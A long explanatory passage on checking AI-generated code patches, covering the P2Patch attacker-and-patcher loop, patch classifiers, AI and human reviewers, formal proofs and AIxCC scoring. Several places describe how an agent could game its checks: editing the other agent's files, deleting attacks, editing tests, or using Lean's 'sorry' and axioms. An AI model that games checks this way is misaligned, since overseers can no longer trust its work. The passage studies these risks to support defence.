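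The test should also check the behavior a user would see. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a command-line tool whose help text left out one option. The benchmark's test called the internal function `usage()` and checked the returned text for the option. A patch that added the option to the printed help text failed because its `usage()` still printed the text instead of returning it. A better test would run the help command and check the output for the option.

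For the `mean` bug, a complete specification of the added test could look like this:

| What to specify | For the `mean` bug |
|---|---|
| The input, and why it is valid | An empty list, which the documentation mentions |
| The required result | `None` |
| The source of that requirement | The function's documentation |
| What may vary | How the function is written, including its internal variables |
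| Versions that must fail | The original program and patch A |
| Versions that must pass | Patch B and a correct patch written in a different way |

The last two rows provide a check on the test itself. The test must fail on patch A as well as on the original program, which shows that it can detect at least one plausible wrong repair. The second correct patch helps show whether the test depends on the particular way patch B works.

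A test can accept more than one result. If a program has to reject a malformed file, the test can require it to exit without processing the file or triggering a sanitizer error, but allow any wording for the message. If the order of a list doesn't matter, the test should compare only the contents. If no source settles what the program should do, as with Matplotlib's canvas, a developer has to decide before anyone can write a fair test.

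## Attacking the patched program to find what the fix missed

An added test exposes an incomplete fix only if its writer thinks of the right input. For security repairs, an AI agent can help search for such inputs. P2Patch, which Iranmanesh and colleagues presented in October 2026, pairs an agent that writes patches with an agent that attacks them.

One agent, the exploiter, attacks the program, and another, the patcher, repairs it. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, manages their work and checks whether each step has succeeded. The system starts with a program's faulty version and a description of the vulnerability, such as the path that untrusted data takes through the code.

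1. The exploiter writes a PoC, and the orchestrator runs it on the original program. If three attempts all fail to trigger the vulnerability, the run ends without a patch.
2. The patcher sees the PoC and edits the code. If the PoC still works, the patcher can correct its patch up to twice.
3. The exploiter reads the patch and looks for a different way to trigger the same vulnerability in the patched program.
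4. If the new attack works, it becomes a permanent requirement. The patcher must now block both this bypass and the first PoC.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for up to four rounds. They end early if the exploiter proposes nothing or its attack doesn't work.
6. The orchestrator replays the earlier bypasses and rejects the patch if any of them works again. It then runs regression tests, and the patcher can repair what they show to be broken.
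7. Two people review the finished patch for problems such as lost features or weakened security checks.

Most repair loops check each new patch against the same crash, alert or test. P2Patch adds a requirement each time an attack succeeds, so a patch can't pass just by blocking the first proof of concept.

The published pseudocode leaves a small gap in the rule that requirements are permanent. If the patcher edits the code during the regression step, the orchestrator rechecks only the first PoC, so the edit could reopen a bypass found after that PoC. Replaying the full list after the last edit would prevent this.

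### Three outcomes and two sets of files

The orchestrator classifies each PoC run as reproduced, blocked (the PoC ran without the harmful effect) or inconclusive, the three outcomes from the second section. The exploiter can add a requirement only with a reproduced attack, and a patch passes only if every PoC under test is blocked. Inconclusive is a separate outcome because counting those runs as blocked would let the patcher pass by breaking the build, and counting them as reproduced would treat a fault in the test setup as a successful attack.

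A patch can block a PoC by disabling the whole feature. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, guards against this with a control, a legitimate action that must succeed in the same run. For example, if a patched program rejects every file, the control fails and the result is inconclusive. However, a real violation also counts as inconclusive when the control fails for an unrelated reason. P2Patch relies on regression tests and human reviewers to catch disabled features.

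The orchestrator also undoes any changes either agent makes to the other's files. It saves a copy of the program's source code before the exploiter runs and restores it afterwards. Otherwise the exploiter could weaken the program and then attack the weakness it had created. The orchestrator does the same for the PoC files when the patcher runs, so the patcher can't pass by deleting or rewriting an attack.

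### How a correct-looking fix leaves a gap

The plexus-utils fix from the second section shows what an exploiter has to look for. The 2016 check compared characters instead of folder boundaries. It stopped the reported attack and every longer chain of `../` that led above the target folder, so replaying variations of that attack would not have exposed the gap. An attacker had to read the comparison and look for a path outside the folder that would pass it.

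The 2025 fix added the missing separator. The patch in openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* also converts both paths to canonical form before comparing them, which resolves shortcuts such as `..` and symbolic links. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026) lists the vulnerability's severity as 8.8 out of 10.

This case illustrates the problem, but it isn't evidence that P2Patch's attack loop is needed, because an agent that patched plexus-utils in one pass without a PoC also blocked the held-out attack that used this gap, in the experiments described below.

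A fix can also block one route of attack and miss another. PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, could load and run code from a local file of tools. Its developers changed two loading routines to require the operator's permission, but overlooked a third. The original attack no longer worked when Garware replayed it on version 4.6.31, but the third routine still ran the planted code. The next version closed that gap, which received its own vulnerability number.

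Garware found the third routine by reading the source and called the loading functions directly, without carrying out a full attack. This was the only one of the six cases where the study compared two separate routes on the same version.

### Results on 101 vulnerabilities

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch on 60 Java and 41 C and C++ vulnerabilities, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. The agents had no web access and didn't receive any vulnerability's public number, official fix or published exploits.

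In 41 of the 101 runs, the exploiter bypassed a patch that had already blocked the first PoC. It found 68 bypasses in total, including four runs with four bypasses each. A system that stopped after the first PoC would have had no sign that these 41 patches were incomplete.

To score the final patches, people wrote attacks that neither agent could see. Of these, 324 worked on the vulnerable program but failed after the official fix. Another 66, covering 40 of the vulnerabilities, still worked after it. Coverage is the share of these held-out attacks that a patch blocks, averaged over vulnerabilities. A vulnerability with no accepted patch scores zero.

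The researchers compared the full system with two simpler versions:

| Version | Coverage of paths the official fix closes | Coverage of paths the official fix leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, without a PoC | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With the first PoC | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With the first PoC and the attack loop | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The mean cost rose from $0.45 per vulnerability for one pass to $2.09 for the full system. P2Patch did better than one pass on 17 vulnerabilities and worse on three, judged by the paths the official fix closes. The full system cost about $165 more in total across the benchmark, or roughly $12 for each net improvement. The study didn't test a one-pass agent with the same total budget, so some of the gain may come from giving the model more chances at the problem.

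### The attack loop and the first PoC

Adding the attack loop raised coverage of the paths the official fix closes for ten vulnerabilities and coverage of the other paths for seven, and didn't lower either for any vulnerability. Both gains were statistically detectable (p = 0.002 and p = 0.016, respectively). The first PoC brought no statistically detectable gain on either kind of path (p = 0.29 and p = 0.50).

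The first PoC may still be useful. The loop needs it to start, and on paths the official fix closes, it added 2.7 percentage points, not much less than the loop's 3.8. Its effect was less consistent than the loop's, partly because the agents attempted a repair only when they had a working PoC, and the exploiter failed to produce one for two of the 101 vulnerabilities.

Giving an agent a PoC can make its repair narrower. Hutool, a Java library, had a vulnerability that let an archive write files outside the target folder. The one-pass agent worked from the description and blocked 80% of the held-out attacks. The patcher, which had a PoC, concentrated on the one route the PoC used and blocked only 20%. The exploiter then found no bypass, so the loop never widened the repair.

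Most of the loop's benefit came from the first round of attacks, which raised coverage by 9.9 points on paths the official fix leaves open. The second round added 3.3 points, the third 2.6 and the fourth nothing. These figures cover the 39 vulnerabilities that the researchers could score at every number of rounds.

### What the 41% measures

The orchestrator confirms that each bypass works and rejects a repeat of an earlier command, but it doesn't check that the new attack takes a different route. The exploiter is instructed to find a distinct attack, but a rewritten version of an earlier one could still count. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore call 41% an upper bound on the share of runs with a semantically distinct bypass.

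However, an attacker may be able to bypass more than 41% of the patches. The search ends at the first unsuccessful attempt, even if that attempt was inconclusive. In four runs, the exploiter found a new bypass in the last permitted round, so further attacks might have succeeded too.

The benefit looks smaller when measured with the held-out attacks. For paths the official fix closes, P2Patch and the one-pass agent tied on 81 of 101 vulnerabilities. For other paths, they tied on 27 of 40. In many of the ties, the one-pass patch had already blocked every held-out attack, leaving no room to improve. The loop found bypasses in 41 runs but raised measured coverage on at most 17 vulnerabilities. In the rest of those runs, it may have blocked real attacks that the held-out set didn't include, or minor variations of attacks it had already blocked.

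People wrote between one and 14 held-out attacks for each vulnerability, targeting paths the official fix closes, so the attacks cover only the routes those people thought of. Iranmanesh and colleagues also leave inconclusive runs out of the calculation, which can raise a patch's score. If a patch blocks three of five attacks, fails to block one and leaves one inconclusive, it scores 75%, compared with 60% if the inconclusive run counted as a failure.

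When an attack still works after an official fix, more evidence is needed to show that the fix is incomplete, because the attack may exploit a separate flaw. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), the agent had to crash the vulnerable version of each program, but some of its inputs also crashed the patched version. According to the paper, these crashes could come from an incomplete fix or a different vulnerability.

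The projects' later history provides some support for P2Patch's benchmark. Iranmanesh and colleagues determined the status of 23 gaps that official fixes had left open. Developers later closed 14 of them, a median of just over two years after the original fix, and in 12 cases they had recorded the same defect. The other nine gaps were still in the projects' current code. The researchers reported all nine, but caution that attackers may not be able to reach every one in practice.

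### When the exploiter finds nothing

Of the 98 patches P2Patch accepted, 22 left open at least one held-out path that the official fix closes. All 22 had passed every automated check and the human review. For at least six of them, the exploiter hadn't found any bypass. One of these was a patch for DependencyCheck, which scans software for components with known vulnerabilities, and it blocked only a third of the held-out attacks.

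Using the same model for both agents may contribute to such misses, since a model that overlooks a route while repairing the code may overlook it again while attacking. The study didn't pair a patcher and an exploiter from different companies, so it can't show how much this matters.

Nor is a low bypass rate a reliable sign of good patches. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other models:

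| Model in both roles | Patches accepted, out of 101 | Runs with a bypass | Coverage of paths the official fix closes | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 100 | 47% | 92.1% | $2.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 41% | 84.7% | $2.09 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94 | 35% | 82.1% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 66 | 31% | 59.4% | $0.16 |

GLM 5.2 had both the highest bypass rate and the highest final coverage. A lower bypass rate can result from stronger patches or a weaker exploiter, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

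GPT-5.6-luna's low coverage comes mainly from vulnerabilities with no accepted patch. Human reviewers rejected 26 (28%) of its 92 patches that passed the automated checks, but only one of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A patch can block every attack found and still be unacceptable for other reasons, so the loop's security checks don't replace human review.

### Scoring earlier repair systems with the same attacks

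Iranmanesh and colleagues also used the held-out attacks to score patches from other systems. They ran LoopRepair, San2Patch and PatchAgent with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the C and C++ vulnerabilities that their benchmark shared with each system's own. The table covers paths the official fix closes, and the last column counts only vulnerabilities for which the system produced a patch.

| System | Vulnerabilities scored | Its coverage | P2Patch's coverage | Its patches that left a path open |
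|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopRepair | 39 | 32.5% | 93.0% | 19 of 29 |
| San2Patch | 33 | 60.8% | 92.2% | 11 of 28 |
| PatchAgent | 16 | 83.6% | 92.9% | 4 of 16 |

On paths the official fix leaves open, P2Patch led by 45 to 50 points, but those comparisons cover only 6 to 11 vulnerabilities each.

The last column is more useful to a developer than the coverage columns, because it shows how often a system accepted a patch under its own rule that was less complete than the official fix. The coverage columns also include vulnerabilities for which the system produced no patch.

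The attack loop explains little of P2Patch's 60-point lead over LoopRepair. In the results for individual vulnerabilities, the one-pass agent averaged about 88% on the same 39 vulnerabilities with no PoC and no loop. Like P2Patch, it used Claude Code, which can search a whole codebase and run commands, and it started from a description of the vulnerability.

In *Well Begun is Half Done*, LoopRepair's developers (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already reported many wrong patches among those that passed. Using the older model GPT-4o-mini, LoopRepair produced passing patches for 27 of 40 vulnerabilities. Human reviewers judged 15 of them correct and the other 12 (44%) wrong. One wrong patch, for the image library libtiff, checked for a missing pointer but not for a number too large for its data type.

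Iranmanesh and colleagues say that LoopRepair accepted each patch based on a single crashing input, but Ye and colleagues say that they used a fuzzer to generate more. If Ye and colleagues are right, the extra inputs didn't prevent the 12 wrong patches in the original study.

PatchAgent scored much higher in its original evaluation, where it repaired more than 90% of 178 vulnerabilities, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026). The two results are compatible because the original evaluation didn't use these held-out attacks and covered far more vulnerabilities.

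### From bounded attacks to complete verifiers

P2Patch borrows its basic loop from counterexample-guided synthesis, a method for generating programs automatically. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, had a programmer write a partial program with gaps and a separate, complete program that defines the right answer. Let P(x) be the right answer for input x, and S(x, c) the output of the partial program when the values c fill its gaps. The task is to

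**find c such that S(x, c) = P(x) for every input x**

A synthesizer proposes values that give the right answers on a few inputs. A verifier then searches for a counterexample, which is an input where the completed program is wrong. If it finds one, the synthesizer must propose values that give the right answers on that input and all the earlier ones.

One of their partial programs marks the rightmost zero in a binary number. Its form is `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where each `??` is a gap, `~` flips every bit and `&` keeps only the bits that are 1 on both sides. A four-bit version could go through the loop like this:

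| Proposed program | Input | Output | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `~(x + 2) & (x + 1)` | 0000 | 0001 | 0001 | Fits the first input |
| `~(x + 2) & (x + 1)` | 0001 | 0000 | 0010 | The verifier returns a counterexample |
| `~(x + 0) & (x + 1)` | All 16 inputs | Always right | | The verifier accepts the program |

The loop has to end because there are finitely many inputs and each counterexample is new. It usually ends long before every input has been used as a counterexample. For a program that counts the 1s in a 16-bit number, 21 rounds were enough to find a version that works on all 65,536 inputs.

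P2Patch also keeps every counterexample, but its exploiter can't search all inputs. When the verifier in the 2006 system finds no counterexample, the program is correct for every input it can receive. A failed search by P2Patch's exploiter shows only that this agent didn't find a working attack within its budget.

This still counts as a form of the method. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) explains that the component that finds counterexamples doesn't have to be able to prove a program correct. If it can, its final answer is much stronger evidence that the program is correct.

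Some repair systems check their patches with a verifier. *Path-Based Program Repair* (2015) uses a model checker, a tool that examines a program's possible executions against a logical specification. If the check finds an execution that violates the specification, the system uses that counterexample to construct the next repair. It stops when the check succeeds.

A language model can take the synthesizer's role in a loop of this kind. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), a model proposes a condition that should hold on every pass through a program's loop, and the solver Z3 returns a counterexample or proves that none exists. The system reached an answer on 133 benchmark problems within one to five rounds. For a vulnerability repair, such a verifier would need a precise statement of which behavior is allowed, but P2Patch starts with only a description of one way the program goes wrong.

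## Judging a patch by reading it or proving it

When there is no precise statement of allowed behavior for a verifier to check, the usual alternative is to have a trained classifier, a language model or a person read the patch and decide whether it looks right. These readers can use knowledge that the tests leave out, such as how a project normally treats missing data, but they can also misunderstand the bug in the same way as the repair agent.

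### Patch-correctness classifiers

A patch-correctness classifier labels a plausible patch as correct or overfitting without seeing a reference fix. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that rely on different evidence. Static classifiers look for warning signs in the code, such as a large structural change or a name that breaks the project's conventions. One of them uses "naturalness", roughly how closely the code resembles what programmers usually write. Learned classifiers convert the change into numbers and use a model trained on patches that people have labeled. LLM4PatchCorrect uses a language model to classify the patch. Dynamic classifiers, such as Invalidator, run the program further, assuming that a correct patch changes little besides the bug.

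Most of these features are only indirectly related to correctness. Patch A, which makes `mean` return 0 for an empty list, is short, tidy and close to the original code, with none of the usual warning signs.

Earlier evaluations often pooled patches from unrelated experiments, and some added human-written fixes to balance correct and incorrect patches. Williams and colleagues wanted the mix of correct and incorrect patches a developer would get in practice, so they used two sets of patches for Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. Within each set, every repair tool had run under the same conditions. One set came from ten traditional tools and the other from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair.

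| Classifier | Source of patches | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share correct before classifying | Share correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Traditional tools | 45% | 13% | 16% | 40% |
| Invalidator | Traditional tools | 92% | 65% | 16% | 21% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 37% | 23% | 37% | 49% |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 89% | 88% | 37% | 38% |

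LLM4PatchCorrect most improved the odds that an accepted patch was correct, but it rejected more than half of the correct patches. On RepairLLaMA's patches, Invalidator accepted right and wrong ones at almost the same rate. So did the naturalness tool, which accepted 79% of the correct patches and 77% of the wrong ones. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because language models write natural-looking code even when it is wrong.

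They also compared the classifiers with picking patches at random. Suppose a bug has N plausible patches, K of them correct, and a developer reads n at random. The chance of finding at least one correct patch is

**1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One Defects4J bug had ten patches, three of them correct. Reading six at random gives a chance of 1 − 7/210, or 97%.

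For each of 45 bugs, the researchers calculated how many patches a developer would have to pick at random to have at least a 95% chance of finding a correct one. Random picking did as well as or better than the classifiers on 71% to 96% of the bugs, depending on the classifier. These figures make the classifiers look somewhat worse than they are. For 16 of the bugs, every patch was correct, so random picking could not do worse than a classifier. Without those bugs, the range is 55% to 93%. The comparison also assumed that a developer using a classifier would read every wrong patch it had let through before reaching a correct one.

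Even so, no classifier reliably saved work. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs. The study didn't include patches from current agents, which rarely give a developer dozens of candidates. When there is only one patch to judge, the last column of the table is more relevant than the number of patches to read, and its best figure is only 49%.

### AI reviewers

A general-purpose language model can also review a patch and explain its verdict. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gave three models the issue and the patch, but no way to run the code. The patches came from 35 versions of mini-SWE-agent working on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the benchmark's tests determined which patches were correct. The table gives the median rate across the 35 versions.

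| Reviewer | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% |

In the running example of 40 correct and 60 wrong patches, GPT-6 Sol's rates would raise the share of correct patches from 40% to 57%, and GPT-5 mini's only to 47%.

On the same tasks, the reviewers accepted failing patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands. A reviewer tested on last year's agent may therefore miss more of the wrong patches from this year's. Its verdicts can also show progress where there is none. When Claude Sonnet 4.5's agent moved to a new setup with higher effort, its test score fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a gain of 9.6 points.

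Some of the failing patches may have been acceptable. Another model, GPT-5.5, examined a sample of the failing patches that most reviewers had accepted and disagreed with the tests on 23% of them. Adjusting for such disagreements lowered GPT-6 Sol's average rate of accepting failing patches only from 37% to 34%.

Li added the agent's final message to some of the prompts to test whether an agent's confident summary of its own work sways the reviewer. Acceptance of failing patches changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the reviewer, and none of the changes was statistically detectable.

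#### Patches that had already passed the tests

Many of the patches Li's reviewers saw would have failed a test run. It is harder and more useful to find the wrong patches among those that pass. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this on 90 Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. They classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, based mainly on the stronger SWE-ABS tests described earlier. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI review.

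The reviewers were three Claude models, each run at three settings for how much work to do before answering. They could read the whole codebase and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected at low, medium and high effort | Mean cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6%, 6%, 6% | $0.12 |
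| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6%, 9%, 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6%, 20%, 11% | $0.01 |

More effort helped, although Opus gained almost nothing beyond the medium setting. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, screening them with Opus at high effort would reduce the share of wrong patches from 16.7% to 8.8%. That is a good return for 12 cents, but Opus would still accept nearly half of the wrong patches.

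The true rate may be lower, because the labels depend on tests that may be too strict. A language model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behavior for only 6 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those 6. For 32 others, the model judged that the issue didn't require it. Opus accepted 8 of the remaining 23, or 35%. No person checked the model's judgments.

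The written reviews were often more informative than the verdicts. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made the patch fail, which a developer who read only "pass" would miss. The reviewer may have decided that the issue didn't require the behavior the patch got wrong.

#### Do two reviewers make different mistakes?

Requiring approval from both Opus and Haiku would let through fewer wrong patches than relying on either one, but more than if their mistakes were independent. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. The published counts imply that 21 patches (38%) were accepted by both, compared with about 13 (24%) if their mistakes were independent. Both models come from Anthropic, so this doesn't show how much a reviewer from another company would help.

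Memory is one possible source of shared mistakes. Given only the issue text, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that didn't already appear in the issues. Shen, Zhang and Wang found that, at high effort, Opus accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it had fully recalled the official fix and 31% when it had recalled only part. Opus may have compared the patch with the fix it recalled instead of with the issue. A repair agent that recalls the same fix could write a flawed version of it, which the reviewer might accept because of the resemblance. But the issues whose fixes Opus fully recalled may also have been harder to review, so the correlation doesn't establish that recall caused the errors.

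#### Whether models favor their own work

A model may also be biased toward answers that resemble its own. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than expected. Some weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also tended to favor answers from other models in their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made little difference.

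Results for code are less consistent. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between solutions to short Python problems. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges chose Claude's about 64% of the time. After the researchers removed differences in coding style, no judge showed a significant preference for its own work. The bias here seems to come from features such as comments and layout, which a reviewer can see even when the author's name is hidden.

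Li looked for the same bias in judges of web-browsing agents. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often.

None of these comparisons used repair patches, so they don't show how much a repair agent would favor its own patch. Using a different model as the reviewer is an easy precaution, but it doesn't protect against a misreading that both models share, which can happen without any favoritism.

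#### Narrower reviewing tasks

AI reviewers look better in some narrower settings. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports about 90% agreement between an AI judge and human reviewers on patches for 79 Linux kernel crashes. The human reviewers compared each patch with the developers' fix, which doesn't exist for a newly reported bug.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a judge that was calibrated to engineers' preferences and used to keep bad patches from reaching them. In a trial, the judge correctly rejected 72 unacceptable patches and wrongly rejected 11 acceptable ones, so about 87% of its rejections were right. These figures don't show how many unacceptable patches it let through.

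### Human reviewers

Maintainers know things about a project that neither the issue nor the tests contain. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 agent-written patches. The main analysis covers patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' original fixes, without being told which patches came from people.

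The maintainers accepted only 68% of the developers' fixes, which the projects had all merged years before. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the agents' benchmark scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

That half includes patches that maintainers rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, as well as patches that failed to fix the issue or broke other code. The agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from an agent as one from a developer.

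Maintainers approved 68% of the fixes that their own projects had once accepted, so one reviewer's rejection is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. An approval isn't conclusive either, since human reviewers passed 22 of P2Patch's incomplete patches.

#### Students judging security patches

METR's experiment measures only whether reviewers accept patches. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, tested whether reviewers can tell correct patches from wrong ones. They showed 72 master's students patches that seven repair tools had written for seven Java vulnerabilities, and asked them to classify the patches as correct, partially correct or wrong. Experts had already classified the patches in the same way, and all of them had passed the projects' tests.

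| Expert classification | Students who said "wrong" | Students who said "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 67% | 10% |
| Correct | 56% | 22% |

These percentages come from the counts that Papotti and colleagues list for each patch. In their summary, they give similar figures for the last column (11% and 24%) but report that students recognized only 43% of the wrong patches, which doesn't match the counts. They conclude that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones. But the students also called more than half of the correct patches wrong, so much of their success with wrong patches came from general suspicion. Most of the students had no experience finding vulnerabilities, and professionals might do considerably better.

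Reviewers may also need to know what to look for. Papotti and colleagues cite an experiment with 150 developers in which asking reviewers to focus on security made them more likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement.

#### The effect of a "checks passed" label

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers told the students that one of the tools specialized in security and let them change their choice of patch. They told half of the students the truth and the other half that an ordinary tool was the specialist. In both groups, more students chose the supposed specialist's patches after hearing this, whether or not the patches were correct. Students who heard the truth switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. Papotti and colleagues attribute these changes to authority bias,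 the tendency to defer to a source that seems expert.

A "checks passed" label could have a similar effect by making reviewers less careful about behavior that the checks don't cover. These experiments don't measure that effect, because METR's maintainers and the students all knew that the patches had passed tests. Measuring it would require showing the same patches to two groups and telling only one about the tests. The label is useful evidence, since a passing patch is more likely to be correct than a failing one, but a reviewer might count that evidence twice, first because the tests passed and again because passing makes the patch look trustworthy.

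People can also make the same mistakes as an agent. A reviewer who knows only the issue, for instance, may treat the issue's one example as the whole requirement.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every input, which no reader or test suite can do for most programs. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person, a solver or a language model then constructs a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic.

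It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, because the checker rejects an invalid step from anyone. Repeated attempts don't weaken a proof either, whereas a patch that passes a test suite on the hundredth try may have passed only because of a gap in the tests.

This holds only if the agent can't change the specification or add assumptions. In the proof language Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and an author can also declare an unproved statement as an axiom. Anyone relying on the proof should have Lean list the axioms it depends on.

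#### Wrong and partial specifications

A proof shows only that the program meets the written specification, as the two patches for `mean` illustrate. Patch A returns 0 for an empty list, and patch B returns `None` as documented.

| Specification | Original | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function never divides by zero | Fails | Proved | Proved |
| For any non-empty list, it returns the sum divided by the length | Proved | Proved | Proved |
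| It returns `None` for an empty list and the average for any other | Fails | Fails | Proved |
| It returns 0 for an empty list and the average for any other | Fails | Proved | Fails |

The first specification comes from the crash report. Proving it is a much stronger check than replaying one crashing input, since it rules out division by zero for every list. Trying to prove that mruby had no memory errors would similarly have exposed its incomplete guard, because other inputs still made the program read the wrong memory. But a memory-safety proof wouldn't have exposed the PHP patch that rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, since raising an error is memory-safe.

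The second specification protects existing behavior. It holds for the original program too, so proving it is no evidence that the bug is gone. Patch A satisfies the first two specifications because it never divides by zero and never changes the result for a non-empty list. Only the third specification, which includes the documented result for an empty list, separates the correct patch from the wrong one.

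The fourth specification is wrong, and it reverses the verdicts. An agent could easily write it after deciding that the average of nothing is zero. If the same agent wrote patch A, the patch and the specification would share that misreading, and the proof would still be valid. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to compare the specification with the documentation. For a small function, this takes less work than reviewing a proof, but a full specification for a large program can be long and hard to check.

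#### Applying proof to repairs

Of the verifier-based systems in the previous section, *Path-Based Program Repair* checks actual repairs but doesn't use a language model. *Loop Invariant Generation* does use one, but it proves only conditions about a program's loops. A repair agent could combine the two approaches by using the counterexample from each failed proof to guide its next patch.

The proof must also describe the program as it will run. Proofs about arithmetic often use exact numbers, while computers usually round. A proof that used exact numbers would have missed the cosine mistake in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Similarly, patch B of `mean` is correct for every list if numbers are exact, but in Python `mean([10**400])` raises an error because the division produces a number too large for Python's floating-point format. A proof could cover this case only if its model of the program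 included Python's limits.

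## What to require before accepting an agent's change

Most programs have no specification precise enough to prove a patch against, so developers have to combine weaker checks. DARPA tried one such combination on a large scale in the AI Cyber Challenge, the competition that PatchIsland entered. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help. The organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in the scored projects.

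### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored patches

Under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a patch earned points only if it met four conditions:

- It applied to the original code, and the patched program built.
- It didn't work by changing the tests or the harness that fed inputs to the program.
- It passed the functional tests, which could include tests written by the organizers.
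- It stopped every known PoC for at least one vulnerability, including PoCs from rival teams and the organizers.

The last condition is much stricter than replaying a single crash. In an example from the guide, one vulnerability has five PoCs, four from three teams and one from the organizers. A system that had found only one of them would need a patch that also stopped the other four. The organizers replayed the PoCs after the deadline, so no system could use the results to adjust its patch.

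The functional tests were not held out in the same way. A system could check whether its patch had passed them and, if it hadn't, submit a new version without lowering its accuracy score. DARPA allowed this because developers also revise their patches after seeing test results, but it means some repairs were revised using the same tests that were used to judge them.

The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

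### Wrong patches that passed the automatic checks

Shen and colleagues cite *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that 16% to 38% of patches from the winning team and Claude Code were semantically wrong, even though they passed every automatic check. The two ends of that range measure different things.

The 38% comes from a separate experiment on the competition's vulnerabilities, in which Claude Code received the PoC and crash report for each one. For 53 vulnerabilities, it produced a patch that built, stopped the PoC and passed the functional tests, but two experts judged 20 of those patches wrong. A simpler agent, MultiRetrieval, was wrong in 26 of 57 cases (46%). It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current agents may do better.

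The 16% comes from the competition's records, which list 6 of the winning team's 37 patches as inaccurate. The runner-up had 5 inaccurate patches out of 24 (21%). Under the scoring rules, a patch could also be inaccurate because it didn't build or didn't stop a rival's PoC, so the 16% may include patches that had failed an automatic check.

Many of the mistakes in the experiment were changes in behavior that no test covered. One patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave pixels at the image's edge the wrong colors. Another, for the archive library Commons Compress, was supposed to reject links pointing outside the target folder, but it also rewrote relative links as absolute ones, which would break if someone moved the folder.

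The team Shellphish had no inaccurate patches, but it submitted only 11. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and filtered patches strictly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the team's perfect score also depended on which vulnerabilities it happened to patch.

### What current systems check

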